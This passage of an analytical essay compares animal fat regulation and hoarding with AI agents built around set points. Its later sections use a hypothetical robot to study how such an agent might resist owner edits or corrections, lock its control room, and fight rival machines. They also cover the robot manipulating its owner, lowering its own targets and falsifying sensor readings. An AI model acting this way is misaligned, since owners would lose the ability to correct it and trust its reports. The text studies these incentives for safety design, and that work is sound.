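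With squared penalties, a month of shortage has a penalty of 400. Tolerating the other machine therefore has an expected penalty of 4 a month, or 480 over ten years, while losing the fight has a penalty of 48,000. A robot that minimizes its average deviation will fight only if its chance of losing is below 1 percent.

A robot that wants never to leave its range weighs this choice differently. If it tolerates the other machine, its chance of staying in range for all 120 months is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30 percent. It will fight if that gives it a better chance, so it accepts up to a 70 percent risk of losing. Losing would mean ten years of shortage instead of one bad month, but the robot treats the two as equally bad because a single reading out of range counts as complete failure. After such a reading, its goal no longer determines what it does.

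Under the second goal, the burden of storage also does much less to limit the reserve. Hauling a crate up the mountain counts against the robot only if it increases the chance of a reading out of range. And if the robot has no end date, even a constant one-in-a-million risk in each period means it will almost certainly leave its range eventually. To keep a real chance of never doing so, it has to make the risk shrink quickly enough over time, for example to 1/*t*² in period *t*. If each stored unit halves the risk, the reserve then grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 20 units by the thousandth period and 40 by the millionth.

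Drastic measures also carry risks. An agent that seized the world's factories to protect one battery would provoke people to fight back, which might threaten the battery far more than any storm. An agent with either goal therefore has reason to hold back while people are strong enough to resist. Bostrom warns against relying on this, because an agent that cooperates only to serve its goal will stop once it expects to do better without cooperating. He also notes that rivals of similar strength may already hold the resources an agent wants, and that nobody yet understands the strategic questions this raises.

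Designers could instead ask the robot to stay in range with a probability of at least 99 percent and to treat anything above that as no better. In the supply example, five stored units leave a 1.6 percent chance of running out and six leave 0.8 percent. The robot therefore stops at six for any positive cost per unit, whether 1 or 0.001. The designers would also have to say what period the 99 percent covers. The other machine at the depot leaves the robot a 99 percent chance of getting through each month, which meets the standard for a month but falls far short of it for ten years.

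## What animals store

A great tit stops putting on fat well before it is as heavy as it could be, even though nobody has given it a target probability of surviving the winter. Animals regulate their energy, water and temperature despite unreliable supplies and nearby rivals, so they are the best available evidence of what regulators do with a surplus. But they are good evidence about set-point agents only if they have set points, and researchers still dispute whether they do, even for body fat, the most studied reserve.

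### Set points in the body

Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, calculate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe eats only 0.27 percent more energy than he burns. He burns about 5,180 megajoules a year and gains half a kilogram. Walking another 150 meters a day would use up the surplus.

The set-point model explains this match with a feedback loop. In 1953, a researcher named Kennedy suggested that fat produces a signal, which the brain compares with a target before adjusting appetite and energy use. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, was discovered in 1994 and seemed to be that signal. People who can't make working leptin eat enormous amounts and become very obese. People also tend to return to roughly their earlier weight after a diet or a spell of overeating.

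Animals overfed through a tube behave even more like Pihlakas's ideal agent, which treats excess as a problem to correct. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes how these animals voluntarily eat less, and keep undereating after the tube feeding ends until their weight returns to normal. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

The settling-point model has no target weight. Suppose a man's weight is steady at 80 kilograms and he burns energy in proportion to it. If he raises his daily intake by 10 percent, he will gain weight until he reaches 88 kilograms, where he burns as much as he eats. His weight then stays steady, like the level of the pond when inflow matches evaporation. Wirtshafter and Davis argued for this simpler model in 1977, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on influential papers about eating and drinking. They thought that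 only the discovery of a set point in the brain would justify the set-point model, and forty years later nobody had found one.

A settling point can't easily explain why the monkeys stopped eating, and a fixed set point can't explain why obesity has risen so much since the 1980s or why people gain weight when they marry or go to college. Speakman and colleagues object to the reply that marriage moves the set point, because a point that moves this easily isn't "set".

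The dual-intervention-point model is a compromise. In this model, body fat has a lower and an upper limit, and the body actively resists only when fat crosses one of them. Between the limits, fat goes up and down with the food supply and the person's habits. This is an acceptable range like the one for the robot's battery.

| Model | When food becomes plentiful | After forced overfeeding |
|---|---|---|
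| Set point | Fat stays near the target | The animal undereats until fat is back at the target |
| Settling point | Fat rises until the larger body burns the extra food | Fat falls only because the larger body burns more |
| Dual intervention points | Fat can rise as far as the upper limit | The animal undereats only if it is above the upper limit |

Speakman and Hall (2023), in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, call the middle of the range a "zone of indifference" and conclude that further experiments to decide between the models are "sorely required". The upper limit is less well understood than the lower one, and according to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, nobody knows how the body keeps its weight below it.

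Appetite also depends on more than shortage. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge proposes that food and the cues for it attract animals directly, and that hunger strengthens the attraction. An animal that has had enough may then still want more, much as Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent overeats when its food carries a bonus for taste. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes how psychologists up to the 1970s mostly thought of a drive as an unpleasant state and of reward as relief from it. Experiments on rats had already produced evidence against this view. Electrical stimulation of certain spots in the brain makes a rat eat as if it were hungry. If hunger were simply unpleasant, the rat should work to switch the current off, but it will often press a lever to switch it on. So we can't attribute all of animals' restraint or excess to set points.

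### Starving and being eaten

*Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions* (Lima, 1986) gives a good explanation of why a bird would stop short of getting too fat, whatever the mechanism. It treats winter fat as a compromise between the risks of starvation and predation. A fatter bird can survive longer when snow covers its food. But it also needs to feed for longer each day to maintain its weight, which exposes it to predators, and it is probably worse at escaping them.

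To see how this produces a limit, suppose a bird without fat has a 40 percent risk of starving over the winter and a 10 percent risk of being eaten. Each unit of fat halves the risk of starving and adds one percentage point to the risk of being eaten.

| Units of fat | Risk of starving | Risk of being eaten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 14% | 16.5% |
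| 5 | 1.3% | 15% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 16% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 18% | 18.2% |

The bird does best with five units. The calculation is the same as for the robot's stored parts, with the risk from hawks replacing the storage penalty. If each unit of fat added two percentage points to the risk of being eaten, the best amount would be four. Lima's simulations likewise predict that birds will carry less fat when there are more predators or the weather is warmer, and more when food often becomes unavailable.

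The total risk hardly changes between four and six units. Speakman and Elmquist (2022) argue in *Obesity: an evolutionary context* that when risk is flat like this, evolution is more likely to have produced a range than a single set point. Natural selection has little effect on fat levels when a slightly fatter bird and a slightly thinner one survive equally well.

They also point out that diminishing returns can't by themselves explain an upper limit that the body defends. Each extra meter of a seawall costs more and protects a town from a rarer tsunami. That gives the town a reason to stop building, but not to knock down a wall that is already too high, which is roughly what the fasting monkeys did with their fat. Getting rid of a surplus makes sense only if the surplus does harm, and Speakman and Elmquist think the harm came mainly from predators.

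The best-known field evidence is from Britain, where pesticides nearly wiped out the sparrowhawk in many areas before it recovered. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995), in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, found that the body mass of great tits had changed with the number of sparrowhawks since 1950, falling region by region as the hawks returned. Individual tits had adjusted their own mass, so the cause wasn't hawks eating the heavier birds.

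A later study suggests that hawks play a smaller part. Furness and Robinson (2018), in *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland*, analyzed over 900,000 records of three species of tit and found that the winter body mass of all three had been falling by about 0.1 percent a year. Birds were lighter when there were more hawks, but around 2000, the change in mass associated with a typical difference in temperature was about 24 times as large as that associated with a typical difference in hawk numbers. The tits also kept getting lighter after the hawk population levelled off in the 1990s. Furness and Robinson suspect that garden bird feeders contributed by making winter food more reliable.

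Warm winters and full bird feeders both make starvation less likely, so these results fit the trade-off as a whole, though they weaken the case that hawks are the main influence. They also suggest that a dependable supply can shrink a reserve, as credit did for Carroll's households.

#### When food is always plentiful

Besides serving as insurance, fat lets an animal live off its reserves instead of going out to look for food. McNamara, Houston and Higginson (2015), in *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality*, model an animal that occasionally comes across a glut and has one target fat level for normal times and a higher one for gluts.

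Suppose an animal's risk of dying in normal times is 2 percent a month, mostly because of predators it meets while foraging. After a glut, it can rest in safety until its fat is back at the normal level. More fat lets it rest longer but also makes it less healthy. So it should keep eating until its risk of dying while resting at that level of fat would also be 2 percent a month.

Switching to a higher fat target when food is abundant works well if gluts are rare. If food is always abundant, the animal stays at the higher target, and its death rate from obesity is about the same as its ancestors' death rate from all causes. Making fat less harmful doesn't necessarily help, because animals in the model respond by storing more, and their death rate under constant plenty can rise slightly. The animals still limit how much fat they store, but the limit is suited to their ancestors' environment,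 where gluts were rare.

Speakman explains human obesity by changes in the upper limit on stored fat. He argues that our ancestors largely freed themselves from predators about two million years ago with fire, weapons and group defense. Genetic mutations that raised the limit then did little harm and spread by chance, which would explain why some people become obese when food is plentiful and others don't. McNamara and colleagues doubt that fire and weapons made foraging so safe. But if Speakman is right, a limit on storage can rise when the danger that maintained it goes away.

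### Stores outside the body

Animals can avoid carrying extra fat by storing food outside their bodies. Rodents are the main hoarders among mammals. Chipmunks, American red squirrels and pikas (small relatives of rabbits) live through the winter on stored food. Some species in the tit family hoard food and others don't, although *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* describes them as otherwise quite alike, and many face the same cold winters.

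Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, argues that hoarders can stay lean and agile for most of the day, then collect food from their stores late in the afternoon and fatten up quickly for the night. An upper limit on fat therefore doesn't limit how much energy an animal controls. Similarly, the penalty for excess in Pihlakas's benchmarks doesn't limit how much of a resource an agent controls.

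Hamsters separate the two kinds of storage unusually clearly. Rats and mice eat more after going without food. Day, Mintz and Bartness (1999) report in *Diet self-selection and food hoarding after food deprivation by Siberian hamsters* that their hamsters ate no more than usual after a fast, but hoarded more. Syrian hamsters do the same, so in both species a past shortage leads to preparation for the next one. Wild Syrian hamsters live alone in burrows and come out for only about 90 minutes a day, at dawn and dusk. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* describes how they recover from a fast by burning less energy and using up body fat while they restock the burrow.

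Whether an animal eats or hoards can also depend on its surroundings. In *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*, hungry Brandt's voles hoarded more if their enclosure allowed it, and otherwise ate more. Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013), in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*, compare people to hamsters because hungry shoppers buy more food to take home. Their claim that people don't typically overeat after going without food seems too strong. In one laboratory study, people with an unreliable food supply at home ate about 700 kilocalories a day more than others when they had free use of vending machines.

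Hamsters that switched to a high-fat diet gained weight and hoarded less, then returned to their earlier rate when they got their ordinary pellets back. This looks like regulation, though researchers know much less about hoards than about fat, including how closely a hoard matches its owner's needs. Some hoards clearly exceed those needs. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in the autumn, which field biologists estimate at several times what it needs. The surplus makes sense because the bird will lose some seeds to rot and thieves. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* notes that some animals store nothing and live by stealing from those that do. American red squirrels defend territories around their stores, so a hoard can also give its owner a reason to control land.

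### The insurance hypothesis

If reserves are insurance, animals should store more when their food supply becomes less reliable, even if they are getting enough to eat. *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (Nettle, Andrews and Bateson, 2017) applies this idea to people and calls it the insurance hypothesis.

The model simulates an animal that finds food in each period with probability *p*. Its chance of survival falls sharply if its reserves get too low and slowly if they get too high. The calculation starts with the last period and finds how much the animal should eat at each level of reserves. It then does the same for the period before, assuming the animal will eat the best amount afterwards, and continues back through 100 periods.

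When food is certain in every period (*p* = 1), the animal should eat only when its reserves drop to 2 units. It should start eating at 4 units when *p* = 0.8 and at 7 units when *p* = 0.4. A less reliable supply therefore raises the target, but there is always a level above which the animal should eat nothing and let its reserves run down.

Experiments on birds broadly support this. In one, ten of eleven greenfinches gained weight when food came at unpredictable times, even though the total amount stayed the same. Competition has a similar effect. Low-ranking willow tits, which others can push away from food, carry more fat than high-ranking ones, and they lost weight when researchers removed the dominant birds. An agent that expects rivals to block its access to resources may build a reserve even when there is plenty for everyone.

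#### Evidence from people

Nettle and colleagues combined 301 results from 125 papers and found that people who couldn't count on having enough food had 21 percent higher odds of being overweight or obese. For example, if 30 percent of people with a secure food supply were overweight, about 34 percent of those without one would be. Controlling for income and similar factors made little difference. However, there were signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, and correcting for this lowers the increase in odds from 21 percent to about 13 percent.

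The average also combines very different results. Among women in rich countries, the odds were about 50 percent higher. There was no clear link among men, and the link was weak or absent among children. In low- and middle-income countries, the average was close to zero. Well over half of the results came from the United States.

Nettle and colleagues offer explanations for these gaps. If extra weight was more dangerous for men over evolutionary time, because they ranged further and fought more, the model predicts that men will respond less to an insecure food supply. But it also predicts that men will be very lean, and their weight has risen as steeply as women's, so something else must be making them heavier. In poorer countries, food may contain too little energy for people to build up the reserves they want. In Trinidad and Tobago, people with insecure food supplies weren't heavier than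 others, but more of them said they were trying to gain weight.

Mata, Dallacker and Hertwig suggested in a published reply that children don't show the link because their parents eat less to protect them from shortages. In another reply, *Towards a behavioural ecology of obesity*, Higginson, McNamara and Dall called for models of how animals use information about their food supply.

Body fat is more likely to be insurance against illness than against famine, because sick people lose their appetite even when food is plentiful. Speakman and Elmquist doubt the famine explanation. Severe famines were too rare, and the survivors are usually those who get hold of the remaining food, who aren't necessarily the fattest. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, men carry enough fat to last about three weeks without food and women about six. This would cover most illnesses, with some left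 over for pregnancy and breastfeeding. Some very obese people carry enough for more than a year, and nobody has identified a danger that would require so much.

#### Later tests

Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, review newer experiments in which starlings gained weight while eating less. In a 19-week experiment, starlings that unpredictably lost access to food for five hours on five days a week gained about 2.7 percent in weight, but ate slightly less in total than starlings with constant access. In another experiment, starlings with unpredictable access ate about 13 percent less and still got heavier. The birds seem to have saved energy elsewhere, partly on maintaining their bodies. Those in the 19-week experiment, for example, regrew their feathers more slowly.

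Zebra finches didn't gain weight in similar experiments, and even starlings lost weight when researchers cut their feeding time by 40 percent. Rats on an irregular feeding schedule gained more weight than other rats once food became unlimited. People who ate irregular meals burned less energy digesting food, but two weeks of this didn't change their weight. Bateson and Pepper conclude that nobody has yet shown directly that an insecure food supply makes people gain weight.

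Recent surveys don't settle the question either. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity* (2026) links severe food insecurity to obesity in an upper-middle-income country, with no difference between men and women. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* (2026) finds the link for moderate but not severe insecurity, and suggests that cheap, poor-quality food is responsible. The insurance hypothesis is well supported for several kinds of bird but is only a plausible partial explanation for people.

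### Storage without foresight

An animal can prepare for winter without knowing that winter is coming. If ancestors that buried nuts in autumn survived more often, their descendants will bury nuts too. But natural selection can prepare animals only for dangers that have already killed some of them. Speakman and Elmquist point out that people can also prepare for a tsunami larger than any they have seen.

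The starlings may be an example of storage without foresight. In one experiment, some birds lost access to food for four hours at a random time each day, while others lost it at the same time every day. Both groups gained about the same amount of weight, although a bird that understood the fixed schedule would have needed less fat. Bateson and Pepper caution that the birds may not have had long enough to learn the schedule. Interruptions in the food supply may also have been nearly always unpredictable in the wild, so starlings never evolved a way to distinguish predictable ones.

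Western scrub jays seem to do something more like planning. Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, kept the birds in one of two rooms each morning and gave them breakfast in only one of the two. When the jays were unexpectedly able to store food one evening, they put more of it in the room where they had gone hungry. In people, information alone can affect food preferences. Women who watched a video about food shortages due to climate change then preferred higher-calorie foods, compared with women who watched an unrelated video.

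Foresight can shrink a reserve, as a perfect forecast did for the robot, but it can also enlarge one, because a planner can prepare for disasters that have never happened.

### How far the comparison goes

Animals are strong evidence that an agent with bounded needs can still have reason to acquire resources. A hamster with a normal appetite fills its burrow with food, a red squirrel drives others away from its territory, and some animals steal food that others have stored. Agents with limited appetites can also cause others large losses. Speakman and Elmquist describe the hypothesis that early people drove elephants and other giant plant-eaters to extinction in many places by killing far more of them than they could eat.

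Most of these reserves stop growing, though, largely because fat slows animals down, seeds rot, thieves find hoards, and every trip to add to a hoard exposes the animal to predators. But the metal parts in the robot's crate keep for decades, and no predators hunt it on the way to the depot. Its main remaining limit is the charge it uses on each trip.

Animals also have a use for surplus that the robot lacks. Seals build up fat and then use it to raise their young, so part of what looks like caution is preparation for a large future need. An artificial agent without such a need would have less reason to build up a store.

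People are the closest example of an animal without the usual limits on storage, since they have few predators and can keep food in freezers and wealth in banks. Many do store far more than they need. But even in the United States, after about fifty years of cheap and plentiful food, fewer than 40 percent of people are obese, so most people's bodies still stop storing fat before that point. The body doesn't monitor money, so it sets no similar limit on savings.

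## Set points that drift

Ground squirrels fatten before hibernation and grow thin during it. The zoologist Nicholas Mrosovsky and colleagues withheld food from some squirrels partway through this cycle. Once feeding resumed, the squirrels went to the weight they would normally have had by that date, not the weight they had started from. Mrosovsky later named this kind of regulation *rheostasis*, in which the body defends a particular level at any moment but that level changes over time.

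In 1988, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced a related term, *allostasis*, meaning stability through change. They proposed that the brain predicts what the body will soon need and adjusts in advance, which can include moving the set points.

We can't always tell from behavior whether a set point has moved. Physiologists usually describe fever as a raised set point, because a person with a temperature of 38 degrees may still shiver and reach for a blanket. But in the earlier example of fever as a detour, the person wants the blanket even though the set point for temperature never moved. Yoshida and colleagues note that agents with fixed set points can look allostatic, because they learn to predict and because their internal variables affect one another.

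The minimum of four parts on the weather station robot's shelf could rise to twelve in several ways. The robot's designers could schedule a bigger stock for every winter. The robot could raise the minimum itself after running out in a storm. A fault could randomly raise or lower the minimum a little each day. Or the owner could type in a new number. The robot can prepare exactly for a scheduled change, but for random changes it can only keep extra parts. It has some control over the experiences that lead it to raise the minimum, and it may be able to influence its owner.

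### A target that rises with use

Experience can make an agent need less. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* defines habituation as a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* models people who get used to stress as agents whose goals themselves change, so that they accept conditions they used to avoid. A robot that got used to a casing temperature of 45 degrees in this way would no longer seek a fan to cool itself.

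Drugs can have the opposite effect. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, assume that a dose of cocaine is rewarding because it raises an internal variable toward its set point. In their model, each dose also raises the set point a little, and the set point slowly falls again without the drug. In the simulations it starts at 100 and can't go above 200.

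The model explains a well-known experiment in which rats pressed a lever for cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake low and steady. Rats with six hours took more and more over the following days, until their intake was 200 percent above that of the one-hour rats. Suppose the set point rises by 7 units for each hour with the drug and falls by 1 unit for each hour without it. One hour of access adds 7 units, and the other 23 hours more than cancel them. Six hours add 42 units, and the remaining 18 hours remove only 18, so the set point ends each day 24 units higher until it reaches its upper bound. The two effects balance at three hours of access, which is also the threshold in the simulations.

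The body removes a roughly constant fraction of the cocaine in it each hour, so maintaining a set point of 200 takes about twice as much of the drug as maintaining one of 100. When a larger supply raises an agent's set point, it therefore also increases how much the agent needs.

The same model fits several other findings. The six-hour rats' intake fell gradually after researchers cut them back to one hour a day, and in the simulation five weeks of limited access weren't enough for a full recovery. When researchers paired the drug with electric shocks, both groups took much less. The six-hour rats soon returned to their old rate once the shocks stopped, but the one-hour rats were still taking less than before three sessions later. In the model, the six-hour rats need the drug enough to try the lever again and find out that it is safe.

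Keramati and colleagues also tested a prediction that earlier set-point models don't make. Their simulated rat keeps its drug level moving around the set point, so it takes a dose only once the level is somewhat too low. If the doses suddenly become smaller, the next one won't bring the level back up, and the rat should press rapidly until it has caught up. In earlier models the rat responds as soon as its level drops to the threshold, so it has nothing to catch up on. When the researchers cut the dose from 1 to 0.125 milligrams partway through a session, 21 rats did take their next few doses in quick succession.

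The model doesn't easily explain why most laboratory animals learn to take cocaine, because it gives the drug no value to an animal already at its set point. Keramati and colleagues suggest that life in a bare cage leaves the animals with a deficit, and they cite experiments in which rats with company and things to do took less of a drug. But they concede that researchers can so far measure the deficit only by how much of the drug an animal takes. Models also differ on which way the set point moves. In *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, drug use gradually lowers a "reward set point" and healthy behavior raises it.

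Measurements of the brain's reward system support the general idea. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes rats that could work for electrical stimulation of the brain. In rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day, the threshold at which the stimulation became rewarding rose steadily, and it began rising before their cocaine intake did. The threshold did not rise in rats with one hour of access.

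A newer experiment suggests a different cause. In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) gave 37 rats a test dose at three stages and measured how much they ran around. By the last test, 22 rats reacted less than at first and 14 reacted more, but the two groups had taken equal amounts of cocaine. How active a rat was before the levers appeared, and how often it went to where the lever would be, predicted its later intake much better. Ramborger and colleagues take this as evidence that the drug's cues had become more attractive. Running isn't a measure of the set point, so this doesn't refute the model. But the rats' intake also rose over a series of two-hour sessions, which are shorter than the model's threshold, although that rise may partly reflect rats learning to use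 the lever.

### Aspirations that keep an agent searching

A designer might make an agent's standards move on purpose. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They simulate agents with a reward of

*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*)

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for the task, *Q* is what the agent has learned to expect from an action, and *ρ* is an aspiration level. The weights *w* determine how much each part counts. As the agent does better, *Q* rises, so the same outcome brings less satisfaction.

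In a small grid with one source of food, agents that only compared their reward with an aspiration collected about 2,097 units over their lifetime, against 1,322 for agents with the ordinary reward. Every place without food fell short of their aspiration, so they moved on to untried places. Expectations helped when the food moved from time to time. An agent with both the aspiration and expectation terms collected 2,846 units, while the ordinary agent collected only 840 because it kept returning to where the food had been.

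An aspiration that is too high harms performance. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to the start, some agents came to assign the start such a low value that they put off eating, lingering near the food and taking needlessly long routes to it. Lowering the aspiration by a tenth halfway through their lives improved their results.

An aspiration level differs from a set point because *r* − *ρ* keeps growing when the agent gets more than it aspired to. But Dubey and colleagues show that dissatisfaction can make an agent learn faster, so designers who want quick learning have a reason to build an agent that doesn't stay content for long. Such an agent loses some of the restraint that set points are supposed to provide.

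### Reserves against a moving target

Suppose the robot's target for spare parts is 10 today, and it wants to be 95 percent sure of having enough. The extra stock it needs depends on how the target moves:

| Movement of the target | Extra parts needed after 1 year | After 35 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2 percent a year | 0.2 | 10 | 62 |
| Wanders at random, yearly standard deviation of 1 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 16 |
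| Wanders in the same way, but also moves a tenth of the way back to 10 each year | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

A target that rises 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years. The random target is equally likely to rise or fall, and its standard deviation after *t* years is √*t*, so the margin is about 1.64√*t*. The margin for *t* = 100 covers only the hundredth year. The robot would need about 19 extra parts to be 95 percent sure of having enough in every year up to then. No fixed stock is enough forever, because a target that wanders freely will eventually pass any level. The pull back toward 10 in the last row removes this problem, as would an upper bound like the one in the cocaine model.

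The robot can check the target every year and adjust, so it needs a margin only for the time it takes to restock, not for the whole century. If a delivery takes a year, the margin is 1.6 parts, and if it takes a month, about half a part. Long-term hoarding makes sense only if the robot expects parts to become scarce or to lose access to the depot.

The steady rise is more serious because it removes the limit on what the robot could lose by doing nothing. If the robot never adds to its stock, its shortage eventually grows by about 2 percent a year and the squared penalty by about 4 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, each year's discounted penalty is about 3 percent larger than the last, so the total grows without limit. Discounting keeps the total finite only if the factor is below about 0.96. An agent whose target is modest every year can therefore have as much at stake as a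 maximizer.

The owner's edits to a target can also justify a reserve. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that the owner will raise the target from 6 parts to 12, which would leave the robot 6 parts short for a month while it restocked, for a penalty of 36. At a discount factor of 0.99 a month, the expected discounted penalty is about 30, so the robot should keep 6 spare parts in the crate if fetching them early adds a smaller penalty. If it doesn't know which target the owner will change, it does better to store things with many uses, such as charge or money.

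### Guarding today's set points

All of this assumes the agent wants to meet whatever set points it has later. Designers could instead have it judge the future by the set points it has now.

Suppose the owner is about to raise the target from 6 parts to 12 permanently. The robot predicts that after the edit it will keep 12 parts on the shelf. That is 6 too many by today's target, which gives a penalty of 36 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these penalties add up to 36 × 99, or 3,564. The trip that drained the battery by 15 points had a penalty of 225, so the robot would make as many as fifteen such trips to prevent the edit. This is an example of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity.

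The robot resists small edits much less. Raising the target by one part has a total penalty of 99, so six separate edits add up to only 594 if the robot considers each one as it comes. But if it foresees the whole series, it will treat the first edit as the start of the full change. Giving the robot an acceptable range instead of a single target reduces resistance more. If the owner replaces a range of four to eight parts with one of six to ten, the robot can satisfy both by keeping between six and eight.

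A robot like this also protects set points entered by mistake. If the owner types 106 instead of 6 and then tries to correct it, the robot will judge the correction by the target of 106 and try to prevent it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the equivalent problem "reward lock-in". (This Carroll is not the economist who studied saving.) They study AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, so their results apply to an agent's own set points only by analogy. In one example, a system learns what Bob wants while he believes in conspiracy theories. It keeps showing him conspiracies, and if he happens to lose interest, it draws him back in.

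An agent that judges its actions by the original goals may still change those goals. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate poetry. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and so change what he wants.

### Moving the set points

If each step is instead scored against the set points in force at the time, the robot no longer has a reason to resist a new set point that is as easy to meet as the old one. But it now has a reason to make its own set points easier to meet. If its battery is at 40 percent and the set point is 60, the penalty is 400 per step. Lowering the set point to 40 removes the penalty without adding any charge.

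Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences and a switch that nobody can reverse. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch. A set-point agent's highest possible reward is zero, so an agent that can stay at its set points without effort has nothing to gain by moving them. If its set points compete, some deviation always remains, so it always has a reason to move them.

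The agent may influence its owner instead of changing its own code. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant that aims for her later satisfaction does better by easing her worries about health until she is content with fast food. The robot could similarly exaggerate how hard it is to reach the depot, so that its owner settles for fewer parts.

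Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. An agent that looks only one step ahead won't begin a long campaign of persuasion. But it may choose clickbait, which pleases people immediately and loses their trust later. An agent with a longer horizon would take that loss into account.

### Falsifying the readings

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the rule that calculates reward from tampering with the information the rule receives. Moving a set point changes the rule, while holding an ice pack against the thermometer as the casing overheats changes the information. Having the agent judge the future by its current reward rule can prevent the first kind of tampering but not the second, because the ice pack doesn't change the rule. The paper also counts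 blocking an update as tampering, so an agent that stops its owner from changing its set points has only replaced one form of tampering with another.

Falsified readings would make some resources worthless to the robot. For example, it would not need a fan if its thermometer always showed 25 degrees. But it would have a reason to protect the ice pack and to keep away anyone who might repair the thermometer. If its set point applied to its best estimate of the real temperature instead of the reading, it would have a reason to keep the thermometer accurate.

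*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether tampering is a minor problem for set-point agents, as it might be because there is a limit to how much relief they can get. In its simulated world, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent got a reward for reaching the goal and further rewards for reducing three growing needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero.

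The needs start at 0.5 each, so the initial drive is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. The terms cancel as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, so no agent can get more than 0.75 in total from relief, however often it resets its needs. Reaching the goal is worth more than that. On the layouts Metoyer checked, the best strategy was to reset once or twice and still reach the goal.

When agents could reset their needs, only 2 of 80 runs solved the task, against 71 of 80 without the reset action. The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they hadn't settled into idleness either. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when the agent also had needs that it could reset. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset made little difference, but with a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the task.

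Metoyer's proof is reassuring about what a perfect planner would do, but the experiment gives reason to worry about an ordinary learning algorithm, because tampering can ruin its training even when the reward from tampering is limited. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues for the more basic remedy of building agents that don't control their reward signals and can't gain control of them.

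### Does the agent accept new targets?

Pihlakas's premise that set-point agents have little reason to resist new targets is partly right. The robot's stake in the edit from 6 parts to 12 is 3,564, while an agent that wants endless paperclips could lose an unlimited number of them. But a set-point agent still has reason to resist if its stake is larger than the penalty for resisting. If changing the lock on the control room has a penalty of 5, a stake of 10 is enough reason to change it.

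An agent that expects such edits will start guarding its current set points if it judges later outcomes by them, and will build up a flexible reserve if it judges those outcomes by its later set points. Pihlakas assumes that expecting edits makes long-range planning pointless, but this is true only for an agent that stops counting penalties once somebody edits it. If there is a 10 percent chance of an edit at each step, such an agent behaves as if its discount factor were 0.891 instead of 0.99, which shortens its effective horizon from about 100 steps to 9. However, an edit would also free it from any penalties it still expected, so it might try to get itself edited.

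Designers have other options:

| How the agent judges later steps | Response to an edit from 6 parts to 12 | Reason to move its own set points |
|---|---|---|
| By today's set points | Resists | Usually none |
| By the set points in force at the time | Accepts if 12 parts are easy to get, and may stock up early | Strong if it can't meet them |
| By today's set points, planning as if nobody will ever change them | Neither resists nor prepares | None |
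| By the set points that would be in force if it had done nothing | Allows the edit and prepares for it | None |

An agent that plans as if its set points were permanent has no reason to block an edit, because in its plans the edit has no effect. But it also won't prepare for the larger winter stock its designers have scheduled. And it has no reason to preserve the owner's ability to edit it, so it might take apart the radio receiver for spare parts.

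Carroll and colleagues consider a more cautious rule, under which an agent may act only if the result is better than inaction according to every set of preferences it might serve. Suppose the robot has 4 parts and the target might be 6 or 12. The robot may fetch two more parts, because that is an improvement under either target. A seventh part would be worse under the target of 6, so it stops at 6. In several of their examples, though, the rule only allows the agent to do nothing.

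The last rule in the table looks the most promising, but it only removes the robot's reason to resist edits that the owner would have made anyway. If the owner was already going to raise the target to 12, the robot gains nothing by changing the lock, since it will be judged by the target of 12 either way. However, owners often edit a machine because of something it did. Suppose the robot empties the depot, and its owner reacts by lowering its upper limit from eight parts to four. If the robot had done nothing, the depot would still be full and the owner would have left the limit alone. The robot therefore judges the future by the old limit and resists the edit meant to correct it.

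## Shutdown

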